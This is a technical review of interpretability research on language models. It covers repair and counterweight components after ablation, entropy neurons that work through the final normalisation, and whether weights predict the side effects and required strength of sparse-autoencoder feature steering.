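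The first head writes much the same vector on every prompt, which ought to make it a good candidate for a static forecast, but the forecast would fail here because later heads erase that vector. This erasure might also be predictable from the weights. Apart from normalisation, an attention head's output is a fixed linear function of its input, averaged over positions according to its attention. If the first head writes nearly the same vector at every position, the average hardly depends on where the later heads attend, and multiplying the stored matrices should show that they write the vector's negative. Janiak and colleagues found the erasure from recorded activations and did not try to predict it from the weights. They also tested the four prompts by changing the head's input, not by ablating the head and measuring the model's final logits.

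Opposing contributions are common in larger models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net, so a net of 10 would consist of about +80 and −70. A small percentage change in the opposing total can therefore outweigh the direct effect of most single components. These totals alone do not show that the opposing components are erasing anything, since two components can have opposite effects without either responding to the other.

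### Repair in small and large models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated the sources of repair on indirect-object identification. A typical prompt in this task introduces Mary and John and ends just as John is about to hand someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Certain retrieval heads find "Mary" in the text and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name the model is already predicting, so when the retrieval heads stop promoting "Mary", the copy-suppression heads lower its logit less.

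In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of an ablation that removed exactly 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
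|---|---|---|
| Suppression before the ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Repair from weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Total repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the lead of the correct name | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |

In the small model, the attribution predicts a loss of 0.5, but the lead slightly increases. In the large model, it overestimates the loss by about a third. Suppression was much weaker in the large model to start with, so there was little to release. The OPT models showed the same trend. Attribution may therefore be a better guide in larger models for this task, but size is not the only influence. McGrath and colleagues found 70 percent repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, though they ablated whole layers and tested factual recall.

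### Directions that oppose the answer they name

An ablation shows how a later component responds to a change of only one size, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component whose opposition gradually weakens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the size of the change. They also chose the components by vocabulary projection, so their experiment tests what those projections predict.

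Ahmad and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements, which came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. The components were single neurons, single attention channels and directions from a standard matrix decomposition. Each component has a fixed write vector that is multiplied by an activation. The researchers looked for write vectors whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens included words for truth or falsity in any language, then fixed a test set before running the dose experiments. Their scan flagged 6,310 such directions in Qwen, and the test set contains 22 of them, so its results may not hold for truth-related directions in general.

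To measure a direction's contribution on one statement, they replaced its activation with its value on the paired statement and recorded how much the correct answer's lead fell. A negative contribution means the lead rose, so the direction had been reducing it.

One or two neurons in each model, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect. Many other directions with equally clear token lists had no measurable effect or opposed the correct answer. In Llama, most changed the correct answer's lead by no more than 0.01 logits. One Qwen neuron lowered that lead by about 2.9 logits on true and false statements alike, although the token it suppresses most strongly is "false", which would suggest that it helps with true statements. The neuron is in Qwen's last layer, so no later layer could have reversed its effect. Its activation must be higher on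 false statements, so it suppresses "false" most when "false" is the right answer. The projection correctly identifies the token, but one cannot tell from this neuron's weights alone which kind of statement activates it more.

### Ablation as a dose

Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the paired statement. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement value v by its dose:

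λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations deliver different doses to different prompts. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then m = 4 and Δ = −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, well past the value for the false statement. If the activations are 3 and −1, the same ablation gives λ = −0.5. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives λ = 0 for the first pair but +1.5 for the second, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. In the real models, average-value ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

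Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and measured every later direction's contribution again. They gave the paired statement the mirror-image dose, so that the comparison stayed symmetrical. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here E is the direction's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the coupling. A direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, by the size of γ when the core moves from +1 to 0. In an ablation study, this rise would look like repair, although the coupling was present before the ablation, like the 0.7x in the anti-erasure example.

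The line works for a Mistral neuron that promotes "false". On true statements, the neuron's fitted values are own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399.

| Dose λ | Contribution on the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

About half of the neuron's opposition comes from the core and the rest from elsewhere. The opposition disappears when the core takes its opposite value, but the neuron clearly supports the correct answer only at doses that no ordinary pair of statements produces. Similarly, 32 of the 53 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could compare predicted and measured sign changes changed sign only at doses beyond −1. Their most striking graphs, in which opposition turns into strong support, therefore depend largely on unusual activations.

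### How well a straight line fits

The fits used doses of +1, 0 and −1. Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contributions at +½ and −½ and compared them with the fitted lines.

| Model | Directions with a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
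| Mistral-7B | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 68 of 81 | 52 | 16 | |

R² is the share of the variation that the lines explained at the two new doses. These doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should fit reasonably well. A quadratic had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, so the true responses are slightly curved, though the quadratic term barely changed the estimated slopes. The results also depend on giving true and false statements separate intercepts. With one shared intercept, the held-out R² for Mistral was −0.41, worse than predicting each direction's average. If that result influenced the choice of formula, the reported 0.65 is somewhat too high.

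Normalisation could account for little of the change in contribution here, at most 4.5 percent in the strongest example from each of three models. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because replacing an activation with its value from another statement need not shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

The lines do not amount to a forecast from weights. They predict the result of one intervention from the results of three others.

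### Estimating the coupling from the weights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the weights predict γ. They calculated the cosine between the core's write vector and each vector through which a later direction reads the stream. This cosine is the write–read product divided by the vectors' lengths. They kept the largest absolute value and expressed it relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

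The resulting alignment score ranked the directions fairly well by the size of γ, with a Spearman correlation of 0.56 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. The calculation uses no text, but it requires knowing the core, which Ahmad and colleagues noticed in recorded activations and then confirmed by intervention.

This score can probably provide a ranking at most. Because it uses a cosine, it leaves out the length of the core's write vector. It also doesn't account for how much the core's activation varies or how strongly the later direction affects the answer. All three factors influence γ.

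Nor does the score indicate whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. Its absolute value removes the sign, and restoring the sign would not be enough for the neurons in these models. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the normalised stream, φ(g) × u, where φ is a nonlinear function. A small push d in the neuron's input changes the product by

φ′(g) u (w_g · d) + φ(g) (w_u · d),

where w_g and w_u are the read vectors for g and u. The two dot products come from the weights, but the factors in front of them depend on the prompt and can be positive or negative. In the earlier two-dimensional example the sign was available from the weights because a plain ReLU neuron responds in only one direction.

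The score also covers only one pathway. It measures how the core changes the content a later component reads, but not changes in which positions attention heads attend to.

The hardest limitation to remove is that the score predicts a direction's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicts γ, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. At λ = +1 the contribution equals own + γ, so a score that tracks one will tend to track the other. Ahmad and colleagues re-estimated γ without the ordinary runs and found correlations with alignment of 0.43 to 0.83, but they accept that this does not fully separate the two quantities. The score may identify directions that matter for the answer in general, and only indirectly those that respond to the core.

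Oskin's work supports comparing read and write vectors at the reader's layer. Describing the writer through the unembedding and the reader in terms of its own layer gave a correlation of −0.02 between connected components. Describing both in terms of the reader's layer gave +0.28. However, the second description uses average states from recorded text, so it is not a static quantity.

### GPT-2 and dormant backups

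Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on components that other researchers had selected, using the published circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small. The core was a pair of attention heads that copy the correct name, and ten heads in the circuit came late enough to respond to it. Seven of the ten followed the affine law, and all seven were counterweights. A known copy-suppression head had the largest coupling, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13.

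One exception had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the copy-suppression head together with the core. The exception had therefore apparently been responding to the core through that head. A pairwise comparison of weights would miss such indirect routes.

The read side of an attention head includes queries, keys and values, and Ahmad and colleagues scored each separately. Alignment with the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with coupling strength, while the correlations for keys and values were about −0.25. This pattern makes sense for heads that locate a name in the text. The choice of pathway matters because the alignment score for the four larger models covers only values and neuron inputs, and in GPT-2 the value weights alone would have given no useful prediction. Even the query result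 is uncertain, since it comes from only ten heads.

The results for the larger models come from one task with a single-token answer. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the same account applies to other tasks, especially longer generation, and whether some backups do switch on. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for such backups by ablating each component twice, once with the main circuit intact and once with it removed. They found "dormant" components whose ablation had little effect when the circuit was intact but a large effect when it was removed.

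These findings are compatible with a fixed coupling. If own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, a component contributes nothing at λ = +1 and 0.4 at λ = 0. It looks dormant at λ = +1 even though its response to the core is the same across the whole range. A true switch would stay at zero for part of the way as λ falls from +1 to 0, then rise. Measurements at only those two doses cannot distinguish these cases, so testing the dormant components would require intermediate doses.

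## Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor in the final normalisation fixed. For most components this mainly distorts the size of the predicted effect, but for a few neurons in the last MLP layer it omits most of the effect. These entropy neurons change how confident the model is about the next token without promoting particular tokens. No attention or MLP layer follows them, so their effects should be easy to predict from the weights.

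Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron that acts through the final normalisation while examining the neurons with the largest weights in a GPT-2 Medium model. Training penalises large weights, so they expected such weights to remain only where they were useful. Most of these neurons fired on the token that begins a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights, in the last layer, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Katz and Belinkov had noticed similar neurons in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream.

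Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. As the activation rose, the divisor increased sharply and so did the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The rank of the correct token hardly changed.

### How a longer stream lowers confidence

Let h be the final stream without the neuron's contribution, w the neuron's write vector and a its activation. The earlier formula for steering after the last layer applies here, with w as the direction and a as the strength. Because the unembedding almost ignores w, the term containing Uw is close to zero, which leaves

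change in logits ≈ (σ(0)/σ(a) − 1) × logits without the neuron.

The neuron adds aw to the stream, which usually makes the stream longer. Normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, so the gaps between logits all shrink by the same factor. The order of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together, as they do at a higher sampling temperature.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and normalisation divides the stream by its length. The unembedding multiplies the first coordinate by 10 to get the logit of "tea" and the second by 10 to get the logit of "coffee". It ignores the third coordinate and always gives "milk" a logit of 0. The stream is (4, 3, 0), and a neuron with write vector (0, 0, 6) fires with activation 2, which makes the stream (4, 3, 12).

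| | Divisor | Logits (tea, coffee, milk) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | 5 | 8, 6, 0 | 88%, 12%, 0.03% |
| Neuron firing | 13 | 3.1, 2.3, 0 | 66%, 31%, 3% |
| Neuron firing, divisor frozen at 5 | 5 | 8, 6, 0 | 88%, 12%, 0.03% |

The neuron doubles the entropy, from 0.37 to 0.74 nats, although its vocabulary projection is zero for every token. It has no effect when the final normalisation's divisor is frozen.

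An analyst who reads the projection as a change in the logits would therefore predict that the neuron has no effect. The same projection is correct when read as the limit of unlimited steering, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. As the activation grows, all three logits approach zero and the three tokens become equally likely. A ranked list of top tokens doesn't help under either reading, because the small differences that determine the ranking have little to do with the neuron's effect.

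### Finding the neurons from their weights

The length of the write vector, ‖w‖, is one clue, but Gurnee and colleagues' search shows that it is not enough by itself. They combined it with the variance of the neuron's effect across the vocabulary. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, define this as

LogitVar(w) = variance over tokens t of (uₜ · w)/(‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖).

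Variance is a better measure than average size because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. But the formula divides by ‖w‖, so a neuron with a low LogitVar can still have a noticeable direct effect if its write vector is very long.

Stolfo and colleagues also explain how such a long vector can have so little effect on the logits. A singular value decomposition splits the unembedding into perpendicular directions in the stream, each with a singular value that gives the size of the logit change from one unit of movement along it. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 such directions, the singular values drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th. The remaining directions form an effective null space, or near-null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. If the columns of V₀ are the k directions with the smallest singular values, the share of a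 neuron's length that lies in this space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖.

Both LogitVar and ρ are static quantities. With k = 12, a random direction in GPT-2 Small would have a ρ of about 0.13, while an ideal entropy neuron would have a ρ of 1.

The boundary of the near-null space is partly a choice. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, also looked for a sharp drop in the singular values but used 40 dimensions for GPT-2, which raises the random baseline to about 0.23. LayerNorm also makes one direction irrelevant by subtracting the mean, so a neuron that added the same number to every entry of the stream would do nothing. Stolfo and colleagues remove this component from the write vectors in advance. Before computing the singular values, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) likewise removes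 components that cannot affect the prediction, which leaves 2,047 dimensions in Pythia-1B.

Why training produces a near-null space is less clear. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, because it encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, particularly the smallest ten or so. A comparison of two models is limited evidence. If the explanation is right, entropy neurons should be more common in models trained with dropout.

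### Ablation with the divisor free and frozen

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change once with the divisor free to respond, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that depends on normalisation is then

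1 − direct effect / total effect.

If ablation changes the loss by 0.010 with the divisor free and by 0.002 with it frozen, for example, the share is 80 percent.

In GPT-2 Small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the effect, leaving only a small fraction in some cases. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also depended most on normalisation. The same held for LLaMA2 7B, where Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 40 of 4,096 directions. ρ, which is computed from the weights, therefore predicted which neurons act through the final normalisation.

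It was less successful at predicting how much of their effect takes this route. For the entropy neurons, the share was around 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training may be responsible. The percentages compare averages of absolute changes, so they don't strictly divide the effect into two parts. Freezing the divisor can make the loss change more on a token where the direct effect and the rescaling work in opposite directions.

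Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation support the mechanism more directly. A search for neurons with long write vectors and uniform effects on the logits found the same three in the original GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary fine-tuned copy and the copy without normalisation. Ablating any of them raised the loss in the original, but they were inactive in the copy without normalisation. That copy's predictions were also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' inactivity explains only part of the difference.

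The ordinary fine-tuned copy is a bigger problem for predicting effects from weights, because it still had normalisation but ablating the three neurons had a much smaller effect than in the original.

### Newer models and post-training

Tighidet and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ had shorter write vectors than other neurons. Searching for long vectors would have missed them, so the researchers selected neurons by LogitVar and ρ alone. A neuron with a short write vector can still have a large effect, because its activation may be high or it may write along a direction in which the residual stream already has a large component.

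Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether these neurons make the model less likely to copy from its context. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", recall "France" or give some other answer. The table shows the results when they set the neurons to their average activations, with the average results for 100 random sets of neurons in brackets.

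| Model | Near-null dimensions | All answers that changed category | Other answers that became copies | Recalled answers that became copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40 of 768 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 48 of 2,048 | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 48 of 2,048 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 96 of 4,096 | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
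| Llama-3-8B | 96 of 4,096 | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying in favour of the model's own knowledge. The table only partly supports this. Ablating these neurons increased copying in four of the models, but the additional copies mainly replaced answers that were neither copied nor recalled. Copies clearly replaced recalled facts only in Mistral-7B.

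The small numbers of changed answers are expected from this mechanism, because the models always chose the most likely token, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which token that is. Models with LayerNorm are a small exception. Their learned vector β adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, so rescaling the rest of the logit can change the order. Llama's RMSNorm has no such term, so the changes in Llama-3-8B must come from the neurons' remaining direct effects on the logits.

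These direct effects can be large. When Tighidet and colleagues set the same Llama neurons to three standard deviations above their average, or to their highest recorded activation if that was lower, 99.5 percent of answers changed category. The write vectors were the same in both experiments, so an analyst could not have predicted from the weights alone whether an intervention would change 1 answer in 200 or nearly all of them.

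*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used the static measures to compare base models with their instruction-tuned or otherwise post-trained versions. Post-training often changes a model's confidence. For each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest write vectors, then kept the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Across five pairs of models, 8 to 10 of the ten neurons were the same before and after post-training, and a ratio combining their length and LogitVar changed by at most about 2 percent of its average value. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

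That conclusion is too strong, because similar write vectors do not imply similar activations. Post-training could make the same neurons fire more often, or on different text, by changing the layers that feed them. The paper did not ablate the neurons, and Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 shows that their effect can shrink even when the same neurons can still be identified from the weights.

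### When the neurons fire

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small by capping its activation at its average. This slightly lowered the loss where the model had predicted the right token, and raised it where the model had given a wrong token high probability. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge against confident errors. Its effect was greatest on repeated text, where a model usually gives one token very high probability. On sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, capping the neuron during the copy reduced the output entropy by up to 70 percent, compared with up to 20 percent for phrases that recurred naturally in web text.

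Repetition activates the neuron partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4.

This connection would have been hard to find by comparing the head's output with the neuron's read vector. For most of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was weak, and it often had the wrong sign, so the heads appeared to suppress neurons that they helped to activate. Other components in later layers probably carry the signal.

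### Whether confidence rises or falls

Even a known activation does not settle the direction of the effect. If h and w have zero mean, the squared length of the stream after the neuron fires is

‖h + aw‖² = ‖h‖² + 2a(h · w) + a²‖w‖².

The middle term depends on the prompt. When the neuron adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream, the divisor grows by 0.5 percent if w is perpendicular to h, grows by 5.4 percent if the cosine between w and h is 0.5, and shrinks by 4.6 percent if the cosine is −0.5. In the three-dimensional example, the neuron would make the model more confident if the stream started at (4, 3, −12), because adding 12 to the last coordinate would reduce the divisor from 13 to 5.

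Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron one layer earlier that behaves in this way. Its write vector has a cosine of −0.886 with the entropy neuron's, and raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. The stream must therefore usually have a positive component along the entropy neuron's direction. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes reduced the entropy. The middle term could explain some of these cases, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest only that the mechanism may be more complicated.

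A clear vocabulary projection does not always make a neuron's effect on confidence easier to predict. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly according to how common each token is. One of them, in Pythia-410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, yet it moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text and makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to favour common tokens even more than their frequency justifies, and that the neuron counteracts this.

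Recorded activations can also mislead, because a direction that tracks confidence may not control it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) mapped how an 80-layer model represents the entropy of its own predictions. In the instruction-tuned version, steering towards states associated with higher or lower entropy barely changed the entropy of the output. But output entropy did depend causally on the model's representation of how surprising the latest token was.

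## Decoder geometry, steering cost and side effects

The length of a neuron's write vector affects what the model computes, but the length of an SAE feature's decoder vector often carries no information about the model, because researchers train the SAE's dictionary after the model. Two studies from 2026 tested whether decoder vectors can still predict the effects of steering and the strength it requires. One examined how consistent and how contained a feature's effects are, and the other examined how strongly the feature must be steered.

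### Length and steering strength

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes giving every decoder vector a length of one as standard practice. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), SAEs trained with a penalty on large activations need this constraint because they could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, do not need the constraint, although it slightly improves their reconstructions.

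Researchers can also rescale the decoder vectors to length one after training and adjust the encoder to match, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did this with their dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. During training they left the lengths free and selected features by activation multiplied by decoder length. Rescaling a feature changes neither that product nor the reconstruction, so the training objective favours no particular length. A vector's final length probably depends partly on its initial length, which was 0.5 in the dictionaries with 32,000 features and 0.25 in those with 128,000.

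In steering, lengthening a decoder vector has the same effect as raising the steering strength α by the same factor. At α = 1, a vector of length 1.5 shifts the activation three times as far as one of length 0.5, unless the experimenter first scales both to length one.

### Measuring stability and collateral spread

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at strength 1 to the final token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. For each feature, 16 passages activated it strongly, 16 activated it weakly or not at all, and 16 were random.

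Let Δᵢ be the change in the logits on passage i, and Δ̄ the average change. Duan's main measures are

stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

collateral count = average number of downstream features whose activation changes by more than 0.05

collateral per effect = collateral count / average of ‖Δᵢ‖.

The downstream features belong to a second SAE, one to four layers later. Absolute stability, unlike signed stability, ignores the sign of each cosine. If a feature changes the logits by a vector v on 60 percent of passages and by −v on the rest, its signed stability is 0.2 and its absolute stability is 1.

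These definitions do not quite match the everyday meaning of a side effect. The experiment has no intended target, so the collateral count includes the downstream features through which the steered feature normally acts. Stability also includes any shift common to all the logits, which does not change the softmax output.

Duan's push was also very small. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average stream length of 772 at layer 20 of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 35 at layer 19 of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They steered at strengths of up to 400 and 10 respectively. Duan steered at different layers, but a push of length 1 would be about 0.1 percent of the first stream's length and 3 percent of the second's. In Duan's screening experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, steering changed the next-token distribution by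 an average KL divergence of 0.007 or less, whereas Lee and colleagues chose strengths that produced divergences of 0.25 and 0.5.

Duan therefore measured something close to a derivative. In a follow-up on GPT-2, the average stability of one group of features rose only from 0.6029 to 0.6036 as α rose from 0.5 to 2, as expected if the logits respond in proportion to α. It is less clear whether the results apply at strengths that visibly change the text.

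### What the weights predicted

Two of Duan's groups of predictors need only the weights. The geometry group contains the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors and the cosine between them. It also contains decoder crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and the largest of these cosines. The direct-logit group describes the vocabulary projection Ud by its length, its largest entry and how concentrated it is on a few tokens. A wider set adds statistics that require recorded activations, such as which features fire together, but leaves out how strongly they fire.

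Duan fitted a regression to the measured results for four fifths of the features and used it to rank the rest. The table gives Spearman correlations between the predicted and measured values.

| Model | Target | Geometry only | Direct logit only | Wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Signed stability | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M | Signed stability | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Signed stability | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
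| Llama-3.1-8B | Signed stability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 Small | Collateral count | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Collateral count | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Collateral count | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral count | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

In every row, at least one of the two weights-only groups comes fairly close to the wider set. Firing frequency, by contrast, never reached a correlation of 0.15 with either target. Even the geometry-only forecast relies on steering experiments, because the regression must be trained on features whose effects Duan had already measured.

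The Llama results also include an artefact of decoder length. In the other three dictionaries, all decoder vectors had the same length, so length could not predict anything. In Llama, the lengths varied by about 26 percent of their average, which suggests that Duan's copy of the dictionary had not gone through the final rescaling. Decoder length correlated at 0.73 with the size of the change in the logits, as expected if longer vectors make the intervention stronger. A stronger intervention also moves more downstream features past the fixed threshold of 0.05. When Duan divided the collateral count by the size of the effect, geometry's correlation in Llama fell from 0.54 to 0.27.

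Duan tested whether effect size alone also explained stability. Duan used a linear fit to remove the part of each stability score attributable to the size of the logit change and the feature's natural activation, then tried to predict the remainder.

| Model | Geometry, before | Geometry, after | Wider set, before | Wider set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
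| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Duan concludes that the signal survives in every model except Gemma. In Llama, it survives mainly in the wider set. Geometry alone kept less than half of its correlation in Llama, and the direct-logit group's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.07. So in the two larger models, most of what the weights seemed to predict about stability was related to effect size.

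### Choosing features in advance

Duan next used the regression to rank and select features that had not been used to fit it. After excluding features with unusually large or small predicted effects, Duan compared the 25 to 32 with the best predicted scores ("clean") against the same number with the worst ("messy") on new passages. The table gives the averages for the clean group, then the messy group. Higher stability and lower collateral per effect count as cleaner.

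| Model | Predictors | Absolute stability | Collateral per effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Geometry | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Geometry | 0.843 / 0.815 | 0.698 / 0.733 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct logit | 0.864 / 0.807 | 0.708 / 0.694 |
| Pythia-70M | Wider set | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Geometry | 0.196 / 0.212 | 0.440 / 0.444 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Wider set | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 |
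| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | 0.216 / 0.209 | 0.221 / 0.267 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct logit | 0.219 / 0.205 | 0.236 / 0.256 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wider set | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Six of these nine selectors use only the weights, which makes twelve comparisons. Two remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing: stability in GPT-2 when selecting by geometry, and stability in Pythia when selecting by the direct-logit group. One problem with the Pythia result is that the clean features also had larger effects than the messy ones. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem, but its practical benefit is modest. The clean group's stability was 0.072 above the messy group's and only 0.032 above that of randomly chosen features.

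Stability differed much more between models than between groups. It was far lower in Gemma and Llama, which had 13 and 15 layers after the steered one, than in Pythia and GPT-2, which had one and four. When effects are equal in size, the average cosine between pairs of passages is roughly the square of signed stability. Pythia's signed stability of 0.88 therefore corresponds to about 0.77 on the pairwise measure that Hoang and colleagues use, and GPT-2's 0.61 corresponds to about 0.37.

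Gemma showed little stability to predict. Its groups had signed stabilities of only 0.07 to 0.10, and completely unrelated changes on 256 passages would score about 0.06, because each change contributes to the average that Duan compares it with. Rounding may partly explain the low stabilities. If the model ran in a common 16-bit format, rounding errors could be about as large as a push this small.

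The best single predictor also changed from model to model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which correlated at 0.47 with the collateral count. In Pythia, the length of Ud best predicted collateral (0.39) and crowding best predicted stability (−0.36). In Gemma, the best predictor was encoder length, which correlated at 0.35 with signed stability. In Llama, the length of Ud best predicted collateral (0.46) and decoder length best predicted stability (0.37), and both correlations depend on the unequal decoder lengths.

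Results changed even between dictionaries for the same model. When Duan switched to the Llama dictionary with 128,000 features, the wider set no longer separated the groups significantly on either main measure, while the direct-logit group now did so on stability. Duan says that the method transfers but the mechanism does not. An analyst would have to run new steering experiments for each dictionary to learn which predictors to trust, so forecasting from weights would save much less work than it is supposed to.

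### How strong a push a feature needs

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used much stronger steering and measured a change in behaviour. For each feature, they looked for α*, the smallest of eight coefficients (from 0.25 to 20) that raised a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared α* with two static quantities: the largest cosine between the feature's decoder vector and any other, and neighbour density, the vector's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours.

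Khan and colleagues kept the 300 features that fired most disproportionately on safety-related prompts, then discarded any that barely changed the output distribution when steered. The ranking from weights therefore covered only features they had already selected using recorded activations and trial steering runs.

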